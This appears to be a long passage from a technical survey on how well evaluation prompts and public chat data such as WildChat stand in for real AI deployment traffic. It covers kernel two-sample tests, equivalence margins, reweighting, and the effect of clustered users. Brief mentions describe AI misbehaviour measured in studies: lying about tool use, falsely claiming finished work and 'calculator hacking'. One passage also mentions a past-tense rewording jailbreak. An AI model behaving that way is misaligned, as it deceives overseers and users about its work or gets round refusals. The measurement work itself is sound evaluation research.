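Researchers outside the large AI companies have to use public collections in place of real traffic, as Kaur did with LMSYS-Chat-1M and Seegmiller and Preum did with WildChat. To measure how this affects accuracy, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three GPT-5 models and compared the results with production rates. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent production data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

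This result is better than one might expect from conversations two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. WildChat even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations long predated that model.

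WildChat is a worse substitute for production data when the traffic is agentic. Six of the eight misalignment categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, relate mostly to tool use and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other categories. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the 3.6× average error they give for all eight, most of which are agentic, so the two figures probably use different definitions of error. Larger errors for the agentic categories are still plausible, because WildChat contains little agentic work. Outside evaluators can therefore use WildChat to approximate ordinary chat, but they have no comparable public sample of agentic traffic that has been checked against production data.

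## From a difference in inputs to the meaning of an evaluation score

Most of the measured gaps between evaluation prompts and real traffic are so wide that almost any test would detect them, but it is harder to say what they imply for the score. Premise 4 is that a test that finds no difference shows P and Q to be close, and premise 5 is that close input distributions give similar scores. Neither premise holds in general, but a version of each holds under stated conditions.

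### Showing that two samples are close

A test can miss a real difference because it has little power. The test at type A alone does so 83% of the time. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, point out the opposite problem. Real distributions are practically never identical, so an analyst with enough data will eventually reject the hypothesis that they are the same. The result of an ordinary test therefore depends heavily on how much data the analyst collected.

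An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the MMD between P and Q is at least a margin θ, and a rejection is evidence that it is smaller. If the null hypothesis is true, a test at the 5% level wrongly declares the distributions equivalent at most 5% of the time. The method comes from drug research, where researchers use it to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

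Liu and Gandy's more reliable version rests on the triangle inequality. Write P̂ and Q̂ for the two samples. Then

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(P̂, P) + MMD(Q̂, Q).

The analyst can compute the first term on the right. The other two measure how far each sample lies from its own distribution, and the analyst estimates how large their sum can get by repeatedly resampling each sample with replacement (the bootstrap). Adding the 95th percentile of that sum, η, to the measured MMD gives an upper confidence bound on the true MMD. The analyst declares equivalence if this bound is below θ. Publishing the bound is more useful than publishing the verdict, because readers can apply their own margin.

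Shuffling labels cannot replace the bootstrap here, because shuffling simulates the case P = Q, whereas the null hypothesis is that P and Q differ. A normal approximation has more power than the bootstrap but becomes unreliable when θ is small. When Liu and Gandy compared images of the digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s, the normal version declared equivalence too often, while the bootstrap version stayed within its intended error rate.

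Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. Suppose the evaluation set and the traffic have the same 60/30/10 mix of coding, essay and medical prompts, and the kernel gives prompts of different types a similarity of 0.2. With 100 prompts in each sample, η is about 0.20, and the smallest margin that guarantees an 80% chance of declaring equivalence is about 0.35. The MMD between that mix and the 30/50/20 traffic is 0.33, so declaring equivalence at that margin would not rule out that the share of coding prompts had halved. The analyst would need about 4,800 prompts per sample to guarantee an 80% chance of showing that the MMD is below 0.05.

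Liu and Gandy suggest setting the margin θ this way when no outside standard exists. The result accurately describes what the samples can show, but the margin then depends on the sample size and not on how much difference the evaluator can tolerate.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, instead set the tolerance from experience, using the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. An evaluator could use the distance between two months of traffic over which the score hardly changed. Their null hypothesis is that P and Q are within the tolerance, so the test suits an alarm that should ignore trivial differences. But they also read a failure to reject as "within tolerance", which is premise 4 with a tolerance added, and an underpowered test will fail to reject for almost any pair of datasets.

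### Statistical and practical size

With a million prompts in each sample, a fall in coding prompts from 60% to 59% is about 14 standard errors from zero. The p-value would be tiny, although few scores would change noticeably. The evaluator also needs an effect size, a measure of the difference that does not grow with the sample size.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, recommends Cohen's d for comparing a named feature between two datasets. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If prompts average 120 words in the evaluation set and 130 in traffic, with a standard deviation of 100, d is 0.1 regardless of the number of prompts.

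An MMD can also be expressed as the share of prompts that would have to change type to produce it. Two prompts with similarity s lie √(2(1 − s)) apart in the kernel's space. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026), a paper on whether repeating an experiment would give similar results, uses the same expression to convert a tolerated dissimilarity into a tolerated MMD. With s = 0.2 between types, the distance is 1.26, so an MMD of 0.05 results when about 4% of prompts change from one type to another. If the similarity between types were 0.9, the same MMD would mean that about 11% had changed.

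Companies often monitor drift with the population stability index, which is the sum of (p − q) log(p/q) over categories of input, where p and q are a category's shares in the two samples. By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 is treated as a reason to act. Ba objects that these cut-offs have no statistical justification, because the values that chance produces depend on the number of categories and the sample sizes. By Ba's large-sample formula, the index for two samples of 50 prompts from the same three-type mix would exceed 0.10 about 29% of the time. The index is also undefined when a category is missing from one sample, as type B is from the evaluation set. For such cases, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite.

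### A failure in a rare region

Even a precise estimate of a small difference does not settle premise 5. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt and never on any other, and that this kind makes up 0.1% of P and 5% of Q. An evaluation with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, will show no failures 59% of the time, by the calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. We could then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57%. That is correct for P, but the model would fail on 5% of users' prompts, about nine times the bound.

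Kaur makes the general point that failures can lie in a region that is arbitrarily rare under the evaluation distribution but makes up nearly all deployment traffic. So without an assumption that links the two distributions, a clean evaluation puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment.

Using more prompts from the same source solves only part of the problem. With about 3,000 prompts, the chance of missing the failure altogether falls to 5%, but an evaluator who found it would still estimate its rate at about 0.1%.

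The shift in this example is not extreme either. If the failing prompts have a similarity of 0.2 to the prompts they replace, the MMD is about 0.06.

### When a small MMD guarantees a similar score

Let h(x) be the probability that the system fails on prompt x. The failure rate is E_P h on the evaluation distribution and E_Q h in deployment. If h belongs to the kernel's function space, the set of functions that can be built from the kernel, then

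|E_P h − E_Q h| ≤ ‖h‖ · MMD(P, Q).

The bound follows from the definition of the MMD as the largest gap in averages over all functions with norm at most 1. The function h/‖h‖ has norm 1, so its gap is at most the MMD. Multiplying by ‖h‖ shows that the gap for h is at most ‖h‖ times the MMD.

Suppose the MMD is 0.05 and the norm is 4. The two failure rates can then differ by at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If benchmark accuracy is 70%, deployment accuracy must be between 50% and 90%, which is a weak but informative bound. If the harm rate in the evaluation is 0.1%, the rate in deployment could be anywhere from zero to 20.1%, which is too wide a range to be useful. To keep the deployment rate within 0.1 percentage points of the evaluation rate, the MMD would have to be 0.00025 or less. With the three-type kernel, the equivalence test above would need about 190 million prompts in each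 sample to guarantee an 80% chance of showing that the MMD is this small.

The norm is a further difficulty. It measures how sharply h changes between similar prompts, and for a kernel that gives every prompt a similarity of 1 to itself,

|h(x) − h(v)| ≤ ‖h‖ √(2(1 − k(x, v))).

A norm of 4 therefore rules out any pair of prompts with a similarity above 0.97 where the model always fails on one and never on the other. But language models have such pairs. Attackers have got models to answer requests they normally refuse by rewording the requests in the past tense, which may barely change the output of an encoder trained on meaning. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.999, the norm must be at least 22, and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap.

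A yes-or-no harm indicator is not in the function space of a Gaussian kernel, because functions in that space are analytic and the indicator is zero throughout some regions but not everywhere. The failure probability of a model that samples its answers may be smoother. The analyst can also replace h with a smooth function g that stays within e of it, which gives the bound ‖g‖ · MMD + 2e. But at harm rates near 0.1%, e must be well below 0.1%, so g must be nearly as steep as h.

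Evaluation results can't establish that the norm of h is small, because h might have a narrow spike between the tested prompts. They give only a lower bound on the norm, since h must fit the observed scores.

The average of any score between 0 and 1 changes by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions, even if the score is not a smooth function of the input. However, samples alone cannot show that this distance is small. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, notes that distributions close in total variation are also close in MMD. The reverse is false. In the example by Gretton and colleagues where Q picks from a fixed list of a million prompts, the total variation distance is 1 but the MMD is about 0.001 or less.

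All of these bounds describe the worst case, and in practice scores may move much less. There is some evidence that larger shifts go with larger losses of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared the image collection ImageNet with four variants, using features from a classifier trained on ImageNet. With 150 images per sample, their tests of which variant was farther from ImageNet gave the same order as the classifier's losses of accuracy. However, four variants are few, and the reported loss of 0.751 on ImageNet-V2 is surprisingly large for a set collected to reproduce the original. An evaluator also can't use an ordering to work out how far a particular score will fall.

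### Inspecting the difference and adding items

After locating a difference, an analyst can first check whether the score depends on it by comparing the system's results on evaluation items near the difference with its results elsewhere. If the system does equally well on both, more traffic of that kind should change the average score little. This comparison works for common errors but not for failures that occur once in a thousand prompts, because a few dozen items from either group will almost always include none.

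If the evaluation set has too few items of some type, the evaluator can write more. Suppose type B makes up 3% of traffic and the evaluator adds 300 type-B prompts. If the system fails on none of them, its failure rate on type B is below 1% with 95% confidence, so type B contributes at most 0.03 percentage points to the failure rate in deployment. The evaluator would have to sample about 10,000 prompts from traffic at random to get 300 of type B.

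In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), a language model rewrote existing items to fill gaps in eight benchmarks. Adding three new items per benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by an average of 33% (range 21% to 39%), compared with 18% for a simpler rewriting method with the same budget. These were gaps in difficulty, so the result shows that a model can rewrite items to a target difficulty, but not that it can imitate a missing group of users. The experiment did not check whether the fuller benchmarks predicted deployment results better.

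### Reweighting the items that exist

New items change the mix, and 300 of them in a set of 1,000 would give type B ten times its share of traffic. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting each item according to how common its kind is in traffic. The weight is the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the probabilities of x under P and Q, and

E_Q h = E_P [w(X) h(X)].

In the three-type example, the weights are 0.5 for coding, 1.67 for essays and 2 for medical prompts. If the system fails on 1% of coding prompts, 2% of essays and 10% of medical prompts, its failure rate is 2.2% on the evaluation set and 3.3% in traffic. The weighted average over the evaluation set gives the 3.3%. This estimate is noisier than an unweighted average because it depends more heavily on some items than others. Here, 100 weighted items give about the same precision as 72 unweighted ones.

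For raw prompts, the ratios have to be estimated. A classifier trained to distinguish equal numbers of evaluation and deployment prompts can estimate them directly. If it gives a prompt probability c of coming from the evaluation set, the prompt's weight is (1 − c)/c. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) instead fits a generative model to each set of prompts and uses the resulting weights to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark without running any code. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish deployment-weighted scores for a few typical settings alongside the usual average, with a separate test for rare, serious failures.

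Reweighting fails where the evaluation set has no items. For type B, the ratio is 0.03/0, and there is no result to give more weight to. The weighted average then describes only the other 97% of traffic, and nothing in the calculation shows this. The evaluation can therefore give only a range for the overall failure rate. If the system fails on 2% of the other prompts, that rate lies between 1.9% and 4.9%, depending on how often the system fails on type B.

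Having one evaluation item of a given type is hardly better than having none. If one of 1,000 items is of type B and its weight is 30, the system's response to that one prompt moves the overall score by three percentage points. Analysts usually cap the weights, which reduces this noise but leaves some of the original bias.

### A worked case: road tests of self-driving cars

The full sequence of testing, locating and reweighting has been tried on road tests of self-driving cars. A new software version may look better only because it met easier traffic, so Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, set out to separate the two effects. They turned each recorded scene into 64 numbers with a neural network. To check the method, they compared scenes driven by the same software version, so that any difference came mainly from the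 traffic and roads. The procedure has three stages:

1. **Global test.** A classifier learns to tell the two sets of scenes apart. The analyst goes on only if its accuracy on held-out scenes, with a margin for chance, is between 51% and 60%. Below that there is too little to locate, and above it the sets differ nearly everywhere.
2. **Local tests.** For each scene, the analyst counts how many of its nearest neighbours come from each set and tests whether the split departs from half and half, with a correction for the number of tests. A support check drops neighbourhoods in which one set is almost absent.
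3. **Local weighting.** Scenes in a region that passes get a capped weight, the region's share of the new set divided by its share of the old one. All other scenes keep a weight of 1.

They chose a classifier over the ME test because they wanted a score for every scene and consider the ME test sensitive to how well its locations are optimised.

The classifier distinguished inputs from different weeks in one region with 53.4% accuracy, and inputs from different regions in one week with 66.5% accuracy. Doubling the excess over 50% gives lower bounds on the total variation distance of 0.068 and 0.33, respectively. Under the method's rule, the analyst would stop at the difference between regions, so the method does not attempt to correct the larger shift. Between weeks, the method identified understandable changes, such as more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks.

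The score was the share of scenes with an uncomfortable driving event. The measured shift of 0.068 between the weeks was easy to detect but had almost no effect on the score, which differed by 0.0016 (6.24% against 6.08%).

Lu and colleagues also used one day of driving to predict the event rate on the next two, with about 90,000 scenes a day.

| | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without weights (Day 1 rate) | 1.100% | 1.100% |
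| Prediction with local weights | 1.141% | 1.165% |
| Measured rate | 1.149% | 1.176% |
| Relative error without weights | 4.21% | 6.49% |
| Relative error with local weights | 0.63% | 0.97% |

Errors under 1% on both days are partly due to luck, because even a perfect correction would typically miss the measured rate by about 3%. Chance could also account for both increases, since the difference between two days' rates has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points even if the scenes are independent. An artificial example with a known answer is better evidence. In that example, weighting reduced the error from 0.063 to 0.018, removing most but not all of the bias.

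The regions also depend on the representation. With 128 numbers per scene instead of 64, the global test still rejected every time, but the local tests found no regions. With 10 numbers, the regions were fragmented and hardly overlapped with those from the 64-number version.

Lu and colleagues state two assumptions that an evaluator of language models would also have to make. First, every kind of input in the new set must also occur in the old one. The support check tests this only roughly, because its cut-off can be anywhere from 0% to 5% of the neighbours, and at 0% it excludes nothing. Second, inputs with the same representation must have the same expected score in both settings. This assumption fails for the flight-booking request, which can cost the user money only in deployment.

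### Replaying real traffic

An evaluator with access to deployment traffic can avoid most of this by using that traffic as the evaluation set, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation. If the replayed prompts are a random sample of the traffic of interest, P equals Q by construction, so there is no shift to test for, no density ratio to estimate and no need for h to be smooth.

The remaining assumption is that the same input leads to the same result. In OpenAI's study, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues add that errors from the environment and from the inputs can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that either was right.

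*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) illustrates this for tool-using customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank. The bank's simulation kept the real tool descriptions, but tools that read or change customer records returned made-up responses in the correct format. Developers used it to find faulty tool calls and a badly configured server, and a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes. By design, the simulation doesn't access real customer records, so it can reveal that an agent asked for the wrong transfer but not how the agent would have dealt with the real account afterwards. Nubank therefore uses the simulation to screen changes and still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

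## Independence: repeated users, conversations and templates

The thresholds and sample sizes given so far hold for i.i.d. items. Real prompts often come in groups, as when one person sends twenty, a program sends a thousand from one template, or a benchmark author writes ten versions of a question. Items in a group resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. Treating them as independent produces too many false positives.

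### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

The i.i.d. assumption combines independence and identical distribution, and either can hold without the other. If an analyst takes one prompt from a random Tuesday user and one from a random Saturday user, the prompts are independent because knowing one doesn't help predict the other. But if people code more on weekdays, the two prompts come from different distributions.

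Suppose half of all users send only coding prompts and the other half send only essay prompts, and the analyst takes two prompts from one random user. Each prompt has a 50% chance of being about coding, so the two are identically distributed, but they are not independent because the first reveals the type of the second.

Items can be exchangeable without being independent, because exchangeability requires only that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. If an analyst randomly draws two items without replacement from three coding items and two essays, the draws are not independent, since drawing a coding item first lowers the chance that the second is a coding item from 3/5 to 1/2. But the draws are exchangeable, since "coding, then essay" and "essay, then coding" both have probability 3/10.

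*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that the permutation test relies on this condition to keep its false-alarm rate correct at any sample size. Grouping breaks the condition. If two prompts from one of the users above are followed by one from another, the sequence "coding, coding, essay" can occur, but "coding, essay, coding" cannot.

### In what sense an evaluation set is a sample

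An evaluation set is a random sample if its makers drew the items at random from a larger pool, such as a question bank or last month's traffic. Most makers write or select the items instead. In that case, the analyst can treat the set as a sample of what such makers would produce or as a fixed list.

If the set is a sample of its makers' output, its items usually come in groups that share an author, a template or a source text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the usual standard error is wrong for such sets, such as reading tests with several questions on each passage. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the ecologist Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for counting repeats as independent evidence. A set of 500 items from 20 templates may provide little more information than 20 independent items.

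The score has the same problem. Kaur's results on clean benchmarks assume "approximately independent trials". If the 520 prompts in the earlier clean-evaluation example were ten versions each of 52 templates, and the model always passed or failed all ten versions of a template together, the bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%.

If the set is a fixed list, P gives each item on it the same probability and gives everything else zero probability. The hypothesis P = Q is then false as soon as one user sends a prompt that is not on the list, so rejecting it is uninformative. The analyst can still measure how far traffic is from the list, or test whether traffic and the list have the same average similarity to a chosen location.

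A fixed list has no sampling noise, which makes those questions easier to answer. With 200 test prompts from traffic, the expected λ at type A is 2.0 instead of 1.0. The analyst has to split only the traffic into training and test halves, and can use the whole list in both. Shuffling labels is no longer valid because it treats the listed items as random draws. The threshold therefore has to come from the variance of the traffic alone.

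An evaluator deciding whether to trust one published score should usually treat the evaluation set as a fixed list, because the score was computed on that list. Treating the set as a sample makes more sense when the evaluator is judging a method of writing benchmarks.

### How unevenly people use language models

A few clients can send most of a service's requests. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service. For one small general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 10 of 25,913 clients sent half. A client can be one person or an application with many users of its own, so some clients' requests are more varied than one person's would be.

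Newer figures on cost and output show a similar imbalance. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that 527 of a tool's 2,635 users, or 20%, accounted for 60.5% of the estimated cost of running the model. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 1% of active users with personal OpenAI accounts had used the coding agent Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens this population generated across Codex and ChatGPT. Neither figure measures the number of prompts, and heavy users may set longer tasks, so the imbalance in prompts could be smaller.

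Turns in the same conversation are also dependent. In 12 hours of DeepSeek-R1 traffic, Xiang and colleagues identified about 57,000 conversations with several turns, averaging 3.5 turns each. The turns are especially similar if the analyst embeds the whole input, because each new input repeats the earlier messages. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.1 billion requests from 314,970 users of one platform. In the two months with data on reuse, most requests shared either almost none or almost all of their input with an earlier request.

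Software sends many of these requests. Nixon and colleagues found that about half of the repeat requests from one user to one model arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, which is too fast for anyone to type. Agents also work in parallel. In one week of June 2026, about 36% of individual Codex users had at least two tasks running at once.

Public collections contain automated traffic too. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) examined WildChat-4.8M, a larger release of WildChat. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. They found 774 such templates, which account for 39% of the conversations. The largest, a set of instructions for a chatbot in a gaming group, accounts for 200,698 conversations, or 6.3%. Nine of the ten largest templates occur in spikes after September 2024, so studies of older WildChat data avoid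 most of this problem.

Grouping in the data can mislead an evaluator who is trying to locate a difference. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected coding-agent sessions from 589 users, 78% of whom contributed more than one session. It also sorted the prompts into topics, and 61% of the prompts in one topic came from a single company's repository. An evaluator who found a test location in that topic might mistake what was mostly one team's project for a common need and write new items for it.

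Prompts from different accounts can also be related. Nixon and colleagues found that many users of one popular model became active within the same period, and suggest that these may be linked accounts, perhaps splitting traffic to stay under the platform's limits. A news story could cause a similar burst among unconnected people, and grouping prompts by account would not reveal it.

### When grouping matters

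Grouping does not always cause false alarms. If an analyst draws single messages at random from a fixed log and asks only about that log, the draws are independent even if only a few people wrote the messages. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues for the general rule that the need for a correction depends on how the data were sampled, not only on whether items in a group are correlated.

Evaluators usually want to know about future traffic as well. The log depends on which users happened to be active, and next month's heavy users may want different things. A template that makes up 6% of this month's log is a real feature of that log, but it may disappear when one customer leaves.

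If millions of people use a service fairly evenly, a random sample of 1,000 messages will rarely contain many from the same person. The risk of this is greater for business services, small pilots and public collections.

Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months and found that individuals' habits changed very little. Light and heavy users differed from each other roughly ten times as much as individual users changed over time. Two prompts from the same person may therefore be similar even if they are months apart.

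### The false-alarm rate of the ME test

Suppose each user sends m prompts, and the similarities of two of these prompts to a test location have correlation ρ. If one similarity has variance σ², the sum over a user's m prompts has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the ratio of this variance to the variance for m independent prompts. Survey statisticians call this ratio the design effect.

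The average difference z̄ in the ME test has its variance inflated by the same factor. The covariance S is not inflated, because it measures the spread of single items. With one fixed location and many users in both samples, all sending m prompts, λ therefore behaves under the null hypothesis like a χ²(1) variable multiplied by the design effect. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the false-alarm rate follows in three steps:

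1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9.
2. λ exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 when the χ²(1) variable exceeds 3.84/1.9 = 2.02.
3. This happens when a standard normal variable is more than 1.42 from zero, which has a probability of about 15%.

| Prompts per user | Design effect (ρ = 0.1) | False-alarm rate, both samples grouped | False-alarm rate, only traffic grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
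| 10 | 1.9 | 15% | 10% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 29% | 19% |

These rates are calculated from an assumed ρ, not measured on real traffic. The correct ρ also differs between locations. If 3% of users send only type-B prompts and nobody else sends any, ρ is 1 at type B, so ten prompts from one user count as one.

When users send different numbers of prompts, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of prompts, so heavy users have a lot of influence. Suppose one user sends 200 of 1,000 prompts and 800 others send one each. The average is 1.25 prompts per user, but m is 40.8 and the design effect is about 5.0.

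When traffic is this imbalanced, more data from the same clients adds little information. If 29 clients send 90% of the requests, as in Alibaba's small-model traffic, two random requests come from the same client at least 0.9²/29 = 2.8% of the time. With ρ = 0.1, 10,000 requests then carry no more information than about 346 independent ones, and a million carry no more than about 358.

### Why ordinary shuffling and splitting fail

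Setting the threshold by shuffling individual prompts does not solve the problem. Suppose P and Q are the same, and each sample has 100 prompts, 50 from each of two users. Each user sends either only coding prompts or only essay prompts, with equal probability. The two samples then contain different numbers of coding users 62.5% of the time, and when they do, their shares of coding prompts differ by at least 50 percentage points. Shuffling the 200 prompts individually almost never produces such a large gap, so the test wrongly rejects the hypothesis that P and Q are the same.

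Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured the same failure on data where each item depends on earlier ones. They compared pairs of samples, each with 500 draws from the same distribution, and generated one or both with a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that produces each random draw from the previous one. At a nominal level of 5%, the permutation test rejected 53% of the time when one sample came from a Gibbs sampler and 68% when both did.

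Splitting one user's prompts between the training and test halves creates a further problem that can be much worse. Jitkrittum and colleagues require the halves to be disjoint, which is enough for i.i.d. items, but halves with no prompt in common can still share users.

Suppose both samples come from the same population, in which every heavy user has a private template. One such user supplies 6% of the traffic sample, and that user's template does not appear in the evaluation sample. A random split puts about 12 copies of the template among 200 test prompts and a similar number in the training half. Gradient ascent finds the template in the training half, and λ on the test half is about 12.8, far above 3.84. There will nearly always be some heavy user's template to find, so the test could reject almost every time. The rates of 15% and 29% apply only to a location fixed in advance.

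### One prompt per user

The simplest remedy is to keep one random prompt from each user. If the users are unrelated, the remaining prompts are independent, and the ordinary ME test and permutation test work again.

However, keeping only one prompt per user changes what the test compares. A test on all the prompts compares the evaluation set with typical messages, while a test on one prompt per user compares it with messages from typical users. If 10 users send 91 coding prompts each and 90 users send one essay each, coding makes up 91% of messages but comes from only 10% of users. An evaluator who wants a failure rate per message needs the first comparison, while one who cares about how the system serves most people may prefer the second.

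In Hicke and Tomlinson's Bing Copilot data, programming made up 5.1% of conversations for people active on ten days or fewer and 8.9% for those active on at least 26 days. Programming would therefore look rarer if we counted each user once than if we counted every conversation.

An analyst could keep one prompt per user and weight it by the number of prompts that user sent, so that the test is again about messages. But this loses precision when usage is uneven. In the example with one user sending 200 of 1,000 prompts, the 801 weighted prompts would be only as precise as about 25 unweighted ones, while keeping all 1,000 and correcting for the grouping gives the precision of about 200.

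Keeping only the first message of each conversation, as Kaur and the LENS study of WildChat did, removes the dependence between turns but not the dependence between conversations by the same person. It also excludes every later turn from the comparison.

Accounts also don't always correspond to individual people. Hicke and Tomlinson had to identify WildChat users by encrypted network addresses, so one person could appear as several users, or several people as one. They removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, along with 677,000 conversations. An analyst can reduce the problem by also grouping prompts that share a long opening, whichever account sent them.

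### Splitting and shuffling whole groups

An analyst who wants to keep every prompt can put all prompts from the same user or evaluation template in the same half, either training or test. In the private template example, all the copies then fall in one half. If that is the training half, nothing in the test half matches the learned location, so it produces no false alarm.

The analyst can also set the threshold by shuffling the labels of whole groups. In the example with two users per sample, there are only six ways to assign the four users to the samples, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/6, or 33%. The test therefore cannot reject at the 5% level, which is reasonable because four users reveal little about a population. As with single prompts, each sample needs at least four groups before the test can reject at that level.

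Group shuffling requires the groups in the two samples to be interchangeable when P = Q. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) allows exchanges only between groups of the same size and warns that this may leave few permutations. If an evaluation set has 500 unrelated items and the traffic comes from 50 users with ten prompts each, no exchange between the samples is possible. The analyst could trim the groups to a common size, but ten versions of a template may still resemble one another more than ten prompts from a user do. The groups would then differ in structure even if P and Q were the same.

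For bursts, the natural group is a stretch of time, such as a day. *A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns* (2025) similarly shuffles blocks of spatial observations, instead of single ones, before computing the MMD. The blocks need to be long enough that events in one have little effect on the next. But longer blocks leave fewer to shuffle, and a month of traffic contains only about 30 day-long blocks.

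### A covariance that accounts for groups

The ME test can also keep its χ² threshold if the analyst replaces S with an estimate that allows for grouping. For each item i, let aᵢ be the list of its similarities to the J locations, and let ā be the average of these lists over the sample. For each group g, the analyst adds up the deviations aᵢ − ā to get a total r_g. The estimated covariance of ā is then

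C = (1/n²) Σ r_g r_gᵀ,

where the sum runs over the groups and n is the number of items. The analyst drops the pairing of items, computes C separately for each sample, and uses

λ = (ā_P − ā_Q)ᵀ (C_P + C_Q)⁻¹ (ā_P − ā_Q).

If a group's items deviate in the same direction, r_g and C are large. If they deviate independently, C is close to the ordinary estimate. With one location, this is essentially the calculation Miller recommends for average benchmark scores.

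In the private template example, the correction lowers λ on the test half from 12.8 to about 1.1, because the 12 copies now count as one piece of evidence. It makes sense to use the same formula on the training half, because otherwise gradient ascent will keep converging on locations that match a single heavy user, and the test will have little power to detect anything else.

The χ² threshold requires many independent groups, none of which dominates. *GYROval* cites Cameron and Miller for a usual minimum of about 50 groups, because the estimated variance tends to be too small with fewer. It gives a false-alarm rate of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test with 11 to 20 groups. By the 50-group standard, traffic in which 29 clients send 90% of the requests has too few groups, however many requests there are.

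The correction can also fail in small evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated benchmarks with groups of related questions and compared several ways of calculating an interval for the score. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals with the right coverage at all sample sizes. That model estimates a score, so it can't directly replace the ME test, but the result is a reason to distrust the test's χ² threshold when there are few groups.

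Another option is to resample whole groups with replacement. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, does this for related benchmark questions. Johnston and colleagues resample whole users to compute error bars for some of their Codex figures. Resampling gives a standard error or confidence interval for the size of a difference, which is often more useful than a p-value. It also needs a reasonable number of groups.

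### The wild bootstrap

When the dependence runs along time and there are no clear groups, an analyst can use the wild bootstrap. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton developed it for the MMD and related kernel statistics. Instead of shuffling the data, it multiplies them by random numbers that change slowly over time. For two samples of equal size n, the procedure is as follows:

1. Put each sample in time order, pair xᵢ with yᵢ, and compute h(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) for every i and j. The average of h is the estimated MMD².
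2. Generate multipliers by the recursion W_t = e^(−1/l) W_(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) ε_t, where W₀ and every ε_t are independent standard normal variables.
3. Compute the average of WᵢWⱼh(i, j). This is one value that MMD² could take by chance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and reject if the real MMD² is above the 95th percentile of these values.

The number l controls how long the multipliers remain similar. With l = 20, the value used in the experiments, the correlation is 0.95 between neighbouring multipliers and below 0.01 between those 100 steps apart. Because neighbouring items get nearly the same multiplier, the simulated values keep the local dependence that shuffling would destroy.

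The table shows how often each method rejected at a nominal level of 5% when P = Q. The centred version subtracts the average multiplier and also works for samples of different sizes. The sounds were artificial tones that varied slowly over time.

| Samples compared | Permutation | Wild bootstrap | Wild bootstrap, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent samples | 4.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Independent sample and Gibbs sampler | 52.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% |
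| Two Gibbs samplers | 68.0% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| Sounds, 300 and 200 items | 97.0% | – | 14.5% |
| Sounds, 900 and 600 items | 99.5% | – | 11.4% |

The wild bootstrap is a large improvement, but the centred version still gave two to three times the intended rate on dependent data. That version would often apply, because evaluation sets and traffic samples usually differ in size.

The guarantee holds only for large samples, and each series must be stationary (its statistical behaviour stays the same over time) and weakly dependent (the influence of one item on later ones fades quickly). The two series must also be independent of each other, and l must grow with the sample size, but more slowly.

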